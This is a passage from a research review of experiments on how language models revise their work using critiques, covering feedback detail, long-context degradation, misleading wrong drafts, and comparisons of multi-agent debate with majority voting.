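Their other reason for using separate critics was that a model asked to look for many kinds of error at once gives good feedback on the first few and poor feedback on the rest. *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) found a similar effect when a large model suggested better instructions for a smaller model that graded summaries on four qualities. The suggestions scored 9.0 out of 10 for how closely they addressed a quality when each call covered only one, but 3.7 when one call covered all four.

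But the more specific suggestions did not lead to better instructions. Darshan and Divekar measured how well the smaller model's grades matched human grades, using a rank correlation where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. The correlation rose by at most 0.007 when one reviser combined suggestions written separately for each quality, and by at most 0.012 when every step handled all four qualities together.

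Merging finished instructions into a single prompt lowered performance. Instructions tuned for each quality had an average correlation of 0.305 when the model used them one at a time, but 0.220 when it received the best ones together, which was below the 0.284 of the original generic instructions. The experiment tested instructions for grading, not for revising ordinary text, but it suggests that guidance that works well alone can interfere when combined.

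### Several requests in one message

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives less reason to worry about overload. It tested five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, on questions for which experts had listed what a good report should contain. The lists averaged about 13 to 26 criteria, depending on the dataset. After each first draft, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a request for changes based on one or more criteria the draft had not met.

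When the requests named more unmet criteria, the agents still acted on most of them, and the reports covered more of the criteria overall. The study's break rate, the share of criteria that the draft had at least partly met but the revision met less well, also fell. The cause is unclear, but a single request may pull the whole report towards one topic, while several may keep it broad.

Revision was nevertheless unreliable. When a request named only one criterion, the agents met it in full more than 90% of the time, but the average break rate was 31%. At that rate, revising a report that had met ten criteria would damage about three of them while meeting one more. The overall coverage score fell for four of the five agents. Even requests to change only the format, such as adding a glossary, had a break rate of 21%.

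Later revisions also undid earlier ones. Sonar Deep Research, an agent from the search company Perplexity, satisfied about 90% of the requests after its first revision, but after its third, only 66% of all the requests it had received were still satisfied. As with the summaries, this is a reason to give the reviser all known requests together. But Chen and colleagues did not compare giving the same requests in one message with giving them in turn.

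The way an agent edits may matter more than the number of requests. OpenAI's agent had a break rate of 29.6% with single-criterion requests on a smaller set of questions. Turning each request into a plan of specific local edits reduced this to 16.1%, and passing the revision to a separate model reduced it to 10.7%. With both changes, coverage rose instead of falling, but the revised reports still had less reliable citations than the first drafts.

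The agents used models from 2025, and newer models can handle some competing requirements very well. In Jiang and colleagues' length tasks, shortening a text could remove a phrase that the task required, but the best models nearly always met both requirements when a program gave them exact feedback.

### Known criteria and self-generated critiques

The requests that Chen and colleagues gave the agents had several advantages that self-generated critiques lack. Nearly all of them were accurate, because they came from criteria that the draft had failed. Like the checklist items in RefineBench, they could also contain information that the agent did not have. Experts had written each list to describe one good report, so its criteria should rarely contradict each other.

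In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing the criteria helps. Five models made several attempts at each of 30 tasks that required reasoning in specialised domains. The table shows the share of initially failed requirements that the best later attempt met.

| What the model received before trying again | Failed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier attempt | 36.5% |
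| Earlier attempts and the fact that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Critiques by a critic that could not see the criteria | 36.8% |
| Critiques by a critic that could see the criteria | 73.8% |

When the critic could not see the criteria, its critiques were no more useful than fresh attempts. In one task, for example, a model playing a strength coach for women had to refuse a request from a member of a men's team, and the criteria required it to give the user's gender as the reason. The first attempt refused, so a critic that could not see the criteria would have had little reason to object.

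Knowing the criteria did not prevent side effects. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 842 revisions from four sets of tasks, and it judged that 44% addressed all the feedback. Many of those still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This was more common on tasks with many separate requirements than on programming tasks.

Chen and colleagues also told the agents only to reflect on their report and revise it, without giving them outside criteria. The break rate was lower, at about 13% on average, but only one of the five agents clearly improved its coverage. Perplexity's agent removed every citation from 68% of its reports. The prompt did not ask for a written critique, so this condition is closer to a second pass than to combining several self-generated critiques.

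### Critiques that contradict each other

No published experiment seems to have deliberately included contradictory critiques and measured their effect on a revision. A simple experiment would give one reviser a true critique, give another the same critique plus one that asserts the opposite, and compare the revisions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real users can give contradictory feedback and that their tests do not include it.

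*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, uses published human reviews as its reference. When two reviewers disagree about the same point, a model decides which opinion to keep by consulting the meta-review, which sums up and weighs the individual reviews. A model whose own critiques contradict each other has no such outside judgment to consult, and must choose between them using the same knowledge that produced both.

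## Experiments that vary how much text the reviser reads

Adding several critiques to the reviser's prompt makes it longer. The p and q model ignores this added length by assuming that the reviser handles the twentieth point as well as the first. But minor points could draw attention away from important ones, the length itself could lower the reviser's performance, and wrong statements could mislead the reviser even when it recognises them as wrong. Researchers have tested all three effects, but with single critiques, meaningless filler or wrong drafts rather than bundles of self-generated critiques.

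### Short and detailed versions of the same critique

In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) varied the detail in a critique while trying to keep its message the same. Seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters translated sentences from British and German parliamentary records in six language directions, such as English to Chinese. Each model then acted as a critic and scored every translation, including its own, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept any comments it wrote with the score.

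One of the seven models, GPT-OSS-20B, then rewrote 29,400 of these comments in a short and a detailed version, with instructions to preserve the score, the main issue and the recommendation. The original translator revised the same draft once with each version.

In one case, the German text said heart disease kills more people than all other causes combined, but the translation had "more than any other single factor". The short comment gave the score, named two mistranslated phrases and recommended revising them. The detailed comment made the same two points but also praised the opening, explained how each phrase departed from the German and justified the score. On average, the short versions were 45% as long as the original comments, and the detailed versions were about as long as the originals.

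The table shows average scores from xCOMET, a program that estimates translation quality. The first three rows cover all the translations, and the others cover the smaller sample with rewritten comments.

| Feedback given to the translator | Average score after revision |
|---|---|
| None (original translations, no revision) | 83.46 |
| Comments from all seven critics, as written | 82.13 |
| The translator's own comments, as written | 81.40 |
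| Short rewrites | 83.30 |
| Detailed rewrites | 80.67 |
| Rewrites with labelled fields | 83.69 |
| Rewrites as a single paragraph | 83.43 |

Short feedback beat detailed feedback in all 42 combinations of translator and language direction. It also scored better on a second scoring program, MetricX-24, in a sample of 1,008 revisions. But translations revised with short feedback scored about the same as the originals, so its advantage was mostly that it did less harm. A second pass without critique did slightly better, raising the score by 0.39 points on a separate sample of 2,700 translations.

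Self-generated feedback lowered the average for six of the seven models. This is weak evidence against self-critique in general, because the critic was prompted only for a score. A critic told to look for specific errors might have written more useful comments.

### How much of the gap comes from detail

The 2.63-point gap between short and detailed feedback probably overstates the effect of dilution. When GPT-OSS-20B rewrote comments almost unchanged, the revised translations scored 1.87 points lower than with the untouched comments. Translations revised with the detailed rewrites scored only 1.46 points below the average for untouched comments, so the rewriting alone could explain that loss. Rewriting may have lowered scores partly because the model often added stray text and formatting.

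Liu and colleagues therefore also had the critics write short or detailed comments directly. The gap shrank to 1.15 points (68.42 against 67.27) on a sample with a different mix of models and languages. Detail alone may not explain that gap, because changing a critic's instructions can also change its judgment.

Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Within each kind of comment, short or detailed, the longer ones did no worse than the others. Adjusting for length widened the gap between the two kinds to 4.0 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that supporting detail may draw the reviser's attention to several places at once, or that short comments resemble the direct instructions that models learn to follow in training. They did not compare short and detailed comments of equal length, a test that would help separate these explanations.

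The other rewrites fit the second explanation somewhat better. Comments rewritten with labelled fields or as a single paragraph did at least as well as the short ones, even though the instructions for those rewrites did not ask for less detail. On MetricX-24, however, labelled fields showed no benefit over the critics' original wording.

Short comments consistently beat detailed rewrites, but they don't always beat the critic's original comments. A further test used two rounds of revision on 1,800 examples from three of the translators. After the first revision, translations scored 81.9 with the original comments and 79.4 with short rewrites. After a second critique and revision, the scores were 78.8 and 78.5, respectively.

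The experiment was also designed to keep the main issue fixed, so that extra text could add explanation but not a new fault to correct. Extra critiques can add both. They could dilute the main point more than one wordy comment does, but they could also contain the only mention of a serious error.

### Longer critiques of web pages

A study of web pages found the opposite association. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write a working web page, criticise it and rewrite it. The critic read the requirements and the page's code but could not run the page. It judged whether the page met each explicit requirement and suggested repairs. A program then tested the rewritten page in a browser.

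The researchers grouped the critiques by length. Rewritten pages averaged 38.5 out of 100 in the group with the shortest critiques and 54.0 in the group with the longest. The pattern was weaker or irregular for critics that the team had trained with other rewards.

Meng and colleagues call this result descriptive rather than causal. They did not assign critique lengths at random, so the long critiques may have been about different kinds of pages. The figures are also final scores rather than improvements, so some pages with long critiques may have already been better before the revision.

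There is better evidence that the critiques themselves helped. The full system scored 41.5 on this test, compared with 40.0 for a version trained to rewrite pages without a critique. On a second set of web tasks, the scores were 38.9% and 26.7%. One round of self-critique and revision also helped models with no special training, raising Qwen3.5-9B from 30.2 to 32.8 on the first test and Qwen3.5-27B from 39.3 to 47.1. However, there was no comparison in which these models revised their work without a critique.

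The tasks may explain much of the difference from translation. Most of the translated sentences probably had few serious errors, so a long comment could add little except explanation. The web pages failed many of their tests, and the training tasks had about 12 requirements each, so a longer critique of a page can describe more real faults.

### Long prompts with harmless filler

A longer prompt could lower a reviser's performance even if every critique were accurate and relevant. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length by inserting filler between the facts of a problem and the question about them. A reviser's prompt often has a similar layout, with the critiques separating the task and draft from the final instruction to revise.

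The problems came from tests of school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and programming, and from a simple exercise in adding three numbers from a list of 50. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered them with up to about 30,000 tokens of essays added as filler. A separate check tested whether the models could still find the facts and the question by having them copy both out word for word.

The models could usually reproduce the problems from a long prompt, but they answered them less accurately. With the prompt extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with the short prompt. Across all the experiments, Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9% to 85% as prompts grew. Much of the loss came within the first 7,000 tokens.

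Another experiment replaced the essays with blank spaces, in case the essays had distracted the models. Accuracy still fell. A further experiment blocked the two models from using the filler at all, so only the distance between the facts and the question changed. With 3,750 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by 1.7 to 11.3 percentage points, depending on the task, and Mistral's fell by 2.1 to 7.3. With 30,000, the losses ranged from 7.9 to 50 points.

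Three commercial models were generally steadier. With 7,500 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on mathematics, 2.1 on multiple-choice questions and nothing on two other tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 7.7 points on mathematics but lost 11.0 on programming. A Claude Sonnet model lost 41.7 points on the multiple-choice questions but no more than 3.8 on any other task.

Sixteen critiques of 300 tokens each would total 4,800 tokens, which is near the shorter end of these tests. Even in that range, adding 3,750 tokens of essays reduced the accuracy of Mistral, a small model, on school mathematics from 70.6% to 49.3%. Useful critiques could outweigh such a loss.

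Du and colleagues reduced the loss by having the model first copy out the relevant facts, then answer the question in a new prompt that contained only those facts and the question. With 3,750 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score to 71.4%. With 26,250 tokens, it raised the score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about long collections of documents.

A reviser could use the same method by listing the points it will act on, then revising from only the task, the draft and that list. Making the list would be harder than the first step in the experiment, because the reviser would have to judge which critiques are true, not just separate the facts of a mathematics problem from an unrelated essay.

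### Newer models at the length of a real bundle

Tests of 2026 models suggest that length alone is a minor problem for a bundle of about 5,000 tokens, though few of the tests used prompts that short. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the large language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, along with Jev, a model that specialises in choosing from fixed options. All three became less accurate as the text grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

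On one collection of reading tasks, Jev answered 93.5% of questions correctly when the text had 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% when it had around 20,000. A bundle of 16 critiques would fall in the first range. A bundle of 64, the most that Tang and colleagues tested, would have 19,200 tokens, close to the longer length. The longer texts came with different questions, so some of the drop may be due to harder questions.

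The same caution applies to *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new information from a prompt and use it. Most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of context but 5% to 10% with more than 32,000. Extra reasoning often made little difference for short prompts and helped more for long ones.

Much of the research on long prompts concerns prompts far longer than this bundle. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens, so even its shortest prompts were longer than the bundle. Extending the range from 128,000 to a million tokens lowered the average model's overall score by 24.3%. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, 2026) reports that the performance of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, was stable up to about 51,000 tokens and then collapsed. That threshold is about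 ten times the size of the bundle, though its exact value is doubtful because the short and long texts came from different datasets.

The effect of length also depends on the task. In *LEAPS* (2026), models recalled facts almost as well from 128,000 tokens as from 8,000, but they became steadily worse at tracking things that changed within the text as length increased. A reviser needs both abilities if later critiques withdraw or amend earlier ones.

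Longer prompts can also make a model reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems when the prompt contained other material. It also reports that performance on a set of olympiad mathematics problems fell by 9% for Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A reviser given more critiques might likewise reason less, and so check each critique less carefully.

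Condensing the critiques first would avoid much of this. In *You don't need long context* (2026), leading models lost little or no accuracy on long tasks when a system frequently compressed their context. The experiments did not involve critiques, but the result supports condensing them, as long as the summary keeps the specific corrections.

### Similar statements and their position

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that length itself does the harm. It tested five small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) on finding a particular statement in a long text. With neutral filler, four of the five stayed at least 97% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them did so up to 32,000. When the filler was statements in the same form as the target, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

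The experiment also measured how much of the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the text, stayed on the right statement. That share accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in losses, while length accounted for 2% to 8%. The result shows that prompts of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. It doesn't fully contradict Du and colleagues, who studied problems that models failed to solve even though the models could find the facts.

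A bundle of critiques looks more like the difficult kind of prompt. If 16 critiques of the Marie Curie draft suggest several different years for the chemistry prize, the reviser has to pick out the right year from many sentences of the same form. But if the critiques agree on 1911, the repetition could make that year easier to find.

A critique's position in the bundle may also matter. Duan and colleagues had three models answer questions about texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and recorded where in the text the sentence needed for each answer appeared. All three models did worst when that sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4%. In a bundle of 16 critiques, the seventh to tenth would be near the middle, so a developer could put the most important critiques first or last.

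Nobody seems to have measured this effect with a real set of critiques. In ReFeed, the order of the feedback had a small effect when one prompt held all of it, but each prompt contained only three kinds of feedback on a single summary.

### Wrong drafts in the prompt

False content may do more harm than minor detail or extra length. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how reading a wrong solution affects the one a model then writes. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight problem sets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and number puzzles, but used only the mathematics problems for the three commercial models because of the cost.

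For each set, three strong open models first solved the problems without help. The researchers kept the problems for which these models produced at least two right and two wrong answers. A model under test then solved each problem either from scratch or after reading one or two of the wrong solutions. It had to check each solution it read, stop at the first fatal error, judge the solution correct or incorrect, and write its own complete solution. The researchers collected 16 answers per problem in each condition.

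The table shows the percentage of right answers on problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, the graduate-level science test.

| Model | HMMT, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | GPQA, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 66.8 | 49.4 | 37.2 |
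| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 58.2 | 35.7 | 31.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 | 47.0 | 16.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 23.3 |

The strongest models lost little, but most open models lost 10 to 20 points on mathematics and often more on the other tasks. Adding a second wrong draft did not consistently lower scores further on the competition problems, but on GPQA it lowered these four models' scores by another 4 to 12 points.

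In another test, Cheng and colleagues gave models up to four drafts, varying how many were correct. When all the drafts were wrong, adding more lowered performance further. Correct drafts usually helped a great deal, although some models still did poorly when wrong drafts outnumbered correct ones.

The models copied wrong answers, and they also tended to reuse the structure of wrong drafts. The evidence comes from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be represented as a tree of operations, and the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another measures how different the two solutions are. For instance, turning (8 − 2) × 4 into (8 − 2) + 4 takes one change. Solutions written after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch.

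These losses come from reading whole solutions, so they may differ in size for critiques. But a reviser normally reads the faulty draft along with the critiques, and it may repeat the draft's reasoning however good the critiques are. A false critique that argues step by step for a wrong answer also resembles a wrong draft, while a short false objection contains much less reasoning to reuse.

### Knowing that a draft is wrong

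A true critique should at least warn the reviser not to trust the draft. To test whether such a warning is enough, Cheng and colleagues repeatedly told the models that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that they must not copy it. Most models still did worse than with no draft, and their solutions to the Game of 24 still resembled the incorrect drafts.

But the warning helped some models much more than others. On GPQA, it raised Qwen3-32B from 34.2% to 54.9%, close to the 57.6% the model scored without a draft. Nemotron-32B rose from 49.4% to 64.9%, compared with 66.8% without a draft. On the HMMT problems, the warning seems to have lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score, which fell from 48.5% to 40.0%.

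On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, several models did better when given a draft labelled as wrong than when given no draft. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 70.6% to 80.5%. The questions are multiple-choice, so the label ruled out one option, as in Huang and colleagues' tests on CommonSenseQA.

These results suggest that, for open-ended reasoning, telling the reviser only that the answer is wrong may be less useful than a fresh attempt. The reviser receives one true fact but also rereads the faulty reasoning. The experiment did not include critiques that locate and correct the error.

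The models sometimes recognised on their own that the draft was wrong. When Cheng and colleagues counted only the runs in which the model correctly rejected the draft, the Nemotron models recovered much of their lost accuracy and sometimes scored higher than they had without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B still scored far lower than it had without a draft, for example 28.5% compared with 51.9% on AIME 2024. These runs may cover easier problems than average, which would make that shortfall more surprising.

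The instruction to check the draft may have caused some of the harm. After reading a wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B scored 20.5% on the HMMT problems with the instruction and 42.3% without it. But removing the instruction lowered Nemotron-32B's score on GPQA from 49.4% to 39.4%. Moving the question to the start of the prompt and the draft to the middle raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on GPQA from 35.7% to 42.5% but lowered its score on the code problems from 81.0% to 55.5%.

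### Cleaning the prompt before revision

Cheng and colleagues also tried two ways of cleaning up a wrong draft before the model used it. In one, the model revised the draft, then solved the problem while reading the revised version. In the other, it wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, then used that strategy to choose which of the draft's steps to keep. The table compares the results for two models. The column for the unchanged draft uses the prompt that doesn't tell the model to check the draft, because the cleaned versions used that prompt too.

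| Model and test | No draft | Unchanged wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT | 58.6 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Nemotron-32B, HMMT | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| Nemotron-32B, GPQA | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |

Both methods helped in all four cases, and filtering sometimes beat starting without a draft, but neither method did so in every case. On the code problems, filtering raised Qwen3-32B from 54.0% to 62.9%, still well below the 75.8% it scored with no draft. Both methods at least double the computation and depend on the model's own judgment of which steps are sound.

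Filtering probably worked well because the model formed its strategy before the wrong draft could influence it. A reviser could likewise outline its own answer before reading the critiques, then use that outline to decide which points to accept. This might help with careless objections, but not with mistakes that the model makes in every call.

Removing text without judging its content is less promising. In experiments with exact feedback by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, deleting the earlier dialogue while keeping the current draft in the prompt made only a small difference to final success.

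Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it judged a draft wrong. They used 40,000 problems with correct drafts and 40,000 with wrong ones. In the examples with wrong drafts, the model identified the error and then solved the problem without referring to the draft. The training raised its score when given one wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. It also made the model worse at using correct drafts. A reviser trained to distrust critiques could similarly ignore more false objections but also miss more true ones.

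## Comparisons with voting and debate

An earlier draft can't mislead a model that starts again from the question alone, so fresh answers are the main alternative to critiques when both have the same computing budget. The usual method is majority voting, which returns the most common of several separate answers, even if that answer gets less than half of the votes. Mirzaei found this method hard to beat with small models.

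Multi-agent debate resembles both voting and critique. Several copies of a model, or several different models, first answer a question separately. Each "agent" then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. After a set number of rounds, a vote usually decides the final answer. The agents don't have to write critiques, but another agent's answer can serve as one if it disagrees with the reader's own. Debate is indirect evidence about combining critiques because each agent revises after reading other answers rather than comments on its draft.

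### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation of why debate often fails to beat a vote. In their model, an agent's belief is a list of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

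Suppose a question has two answers, and five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, so each agent is right 60% of the time. If they answer independently, a majority vote is right 68% of the time, by the same binomial formula as for critiques.

Now suppose they debate. On average, three of the five answers are right, so an agent that reads all five, including its own, will have an average weight of 6 + 3 = 9 out of 15 on the right answer, which is still 60%. Its belief in the right answer rises to 11/15 (73%) if all five are right and falls to 7/15 (47%) if only one is. The changes average to zero across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

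A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Choi and colleagues proved that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if that belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Identical copies of a model that all read each other meet this condition. If an agent instead reads answers from better-informed agents, the condition fails and the agent's expected belief in the right answer would rise.

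A vote after a debate can still raise accuracy above 60%, but by then the agents have read the same answers and their beliefs have shifted together. In the example, a vote after one round of debate is right 67.5% of the time, slightly less often than an immediate vote. If the agents start with weights of only 0.6 and 0.4, the five answers easily outweigh their own beliefs, and accuracy drops to 64.6%.

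Condorcet's jury theorem on majority voting requires each voter to be right more often than not, but Choi and colleagues show that with several possible answers, the right one only has to be more likely than any other.

### Debate and voting in experiments

Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and everyday knowledge. The table shows average accuracy when every agent read all the others' answers.

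| Method | Answers written per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Immediate vote | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds of debate, then a vote | 20 | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The immediate vote was more accurate than debate even though it used at most a third as many calls. Choi and colleagues also report that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat over the rounds, as the theorem predicts. Arithmetic looks like an exception, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 81% alone, 99% with a vote and 67% after five rounds of debate. A neutral debate should not end below a single agent's accuracy, so reading the other answers probably introduced more errors than it corrected.

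Debate beat voting in a few cases. When the agents had different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, they scored 84.2% on the medical questions after two rounds of debate and 82.4% with a vote. But on school mathematics, a similar team with personas such as a lawyer and an economist scored 80.3% after debate and 93.7% with a vote.

To find out how much debate could gain from a reliable signal, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock in each right answer as soon as an agent gave it. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate. They then replaced the answer key with the majority answer from the previous round. In one version, agents kept their answer if it matched the majority, and in the other, they switched to the majority answer 30% of the time. Both versions improved on ordinary debate, but neither exceeded 76.3%,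 slightly below the accuracy of an immediate vote.

### Confidence and diversity

In the belief model, a hesitant wrong answer counts as much as a confident right one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. They trained agents to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 and to take the other agents' ratings into account. If more confident answers are more likely to be right, the expected belief in the right answer rises with each round. In the earlier example, giving right answers 1.5 times the weight of wrong ones would raise this belief from 60% to about 63% after one round.

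Their other change breaks none of the theorem's assumptions about how agents update. A program generates ten answers and starts the debate with five chosen to include as many different answers as possible, instead of five random ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%.

Variety can also make the starting position worse. Suppose eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways. The program will include both wrong answers, so the share of right answers falls from 80% to 60%. The change then helps only if the agents can recognise the right answer. On the full MMLU test of general knowledge, it led to lower accuracy than a majority vote for both models (74.3% against 76.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 68.7% against 71.1% for Llama 3.1 8B). Over 26,624 ordinary debates with each model, the number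 of different starting answers barely correlated with the gain from debate (0.07 and 0.02).

The two changes together did better. On GPQA, which Zhu and colleagues kept out of training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.1%, compared with 33.5% for a vote and 33.9% for ordinary debate. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.2%, compared with 29.0% for a vote. But versions trained only to pick the best answer, with no reward for accurate confidence scores, reached 35.3% and 35.0%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training the agents to use each other's answers. The main comparison also lacks a vote weighted by confidence, which would use the same scores without debate.

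### Training agents to criticise what they read

The belief model also assumes that agents only count answers and never judge the reasoning behind them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a "private critique", which is extra weight that an agent assigns after thinking about what it has read. They proved that its expected belief then changes by

(critique weight on the right answer − total critique weight × current belief) / new total weight.

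Suppose the agents again have weights of 6 and 4, and each critique assigns five units of weight. If four of those units go to the right answer, the numerator is 4 − 5 × 0.6 = 1. The new total is 10 + 5 + 5 = 20, so the expected belief rises by 5 points to 65%. If only two units go to the right answer, the belief falls by 5 points to 55%. Self-critique therefore helps only when it gives the right answer a larger share of the weight than the agent already does.

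The gains also shrink with each round. If the numerator stays at 1, the second round adds 3.3 points and the third adds 2.5, because the total weight grows. Meanwhile, the agents become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy in their debates usually peaked after a few rounds and then declined.

In this training method, a model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem and picks two, usually with different answers. The model then reads both and answers again, and is rewarded if the new answer is right. The control had the same kind of training without the paired solutions. The table shows the average accuracy of five agents on four mathematics tests, before and after one round of debate. In the version shown, each pair contained the two most common answers.

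| Model and training | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary training | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, debate training | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, debate training | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, debate training | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

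With ordinary training, debate made almost no difference, which fits the theorem. Debate training made it useful, especially for the largest model. However, the vote after debate required ten answers and the vote before it only five, so it is harder to tell whether debate was the best use of the calls. In a separate evaluation, the debate-trained 8B model reached 65.0% with a plain vote over 32 answers (four answers on one of the tests). An equal-compute comparison would need a plain vote over ten answers.

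### Recovering right answers that the vote misses

Debate can beat a vote by rescuing a right answer that only a minority of agents gave. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the questions into three groups. The vote is right on some, wrong on others although at least one agent is right, and wrong on the rest because no agent is right. The gain from debate is then

share with a right minority × recovery rate + share with no right answer × discovery rate − share where the vote is right × damage rate.

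Suppose the vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, a minority has the right answer on 20, and nobody has it on 10. If debate recovers the right answer on 30% of the 20, discovers it on 10% of the 10, and loses it on 5% of the 70, accuracy rises by 6 + 1 − 3.5 = 3.5 percentage points. If debate loses the right answer on 10% of the 70 instead, the gain is zero. The calculation is the same as with fix and break rates, except that it starts from the vote's answer instead of a single draft.

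Zhao and colleagues tried to make right minority answers more common. They made many variants of a model by adding small random changes to its parameters, then picked four that tended to be right on different questions. They also gave the agents a debate prompt meant to make them weigh evidence. This prompt drops the theorem's assumption that an answer gains influence only through the number of agents who give it. The variety of agents, like the varied starting answers in the study by Zhu and colleagues, only gives the debate a wider range of answers to consider.

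The table shows average accuracy over eight sets of questions, with matched computing budgets.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 20 answers from one model | 71.6% | 58.2% |
| Vote over 20 answers from model variants | 75.5% | 60.7% |
| Debate among four copies | 74.8% | 60.1% |
| Debate among four variants, picked by agreement | 76.2% | 61.5% |
| Debate among four variants, picked with an answer key | 77.0% | 62.6% |

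Ordinary debate beat ordinary voting here, unlike in the experiments by Choi and colleagues. For Qwen3-4B, however, 2.5 points of the 3.2-point advantage came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. OLMo-3-7B did better with voting than with debate on both mathematics tests. Voting over model variants also produced much of the gain without debate.

Another control isolates the effect of debate. Across four groups of agents and five tests, a vote on the agents' first answers was right 76.1% of the time. Adding a model to judge those answers raised accuracy only to 76.5%, but using the same judge after two or three rounds of debate raised it to 78.3–78.5%. The agents therefore gained about two points by reading each other's answers and revising their own.

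Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to the quality of an argument. They took right and wrong explanations of equal length, removed the stated answers, and showed each kind to two models. On both tests, both models favoured the right answer more after the right explanations than after the wrong ones. But a model that was swayed by every argument it read would give the same result, so this doesn't show that the models can distinguish good reasoning from bad.

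### Debating only when the model is unsure

Leaving confident answers alone can also improve the balance by lowering the damage rate. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), a lead agent answers first, and the system measures the model's confidence in the words of its final answer. If confidence is high enough, the process stops. Otherwise a second agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still too low, further agents offer support or expert advice, one at a time.

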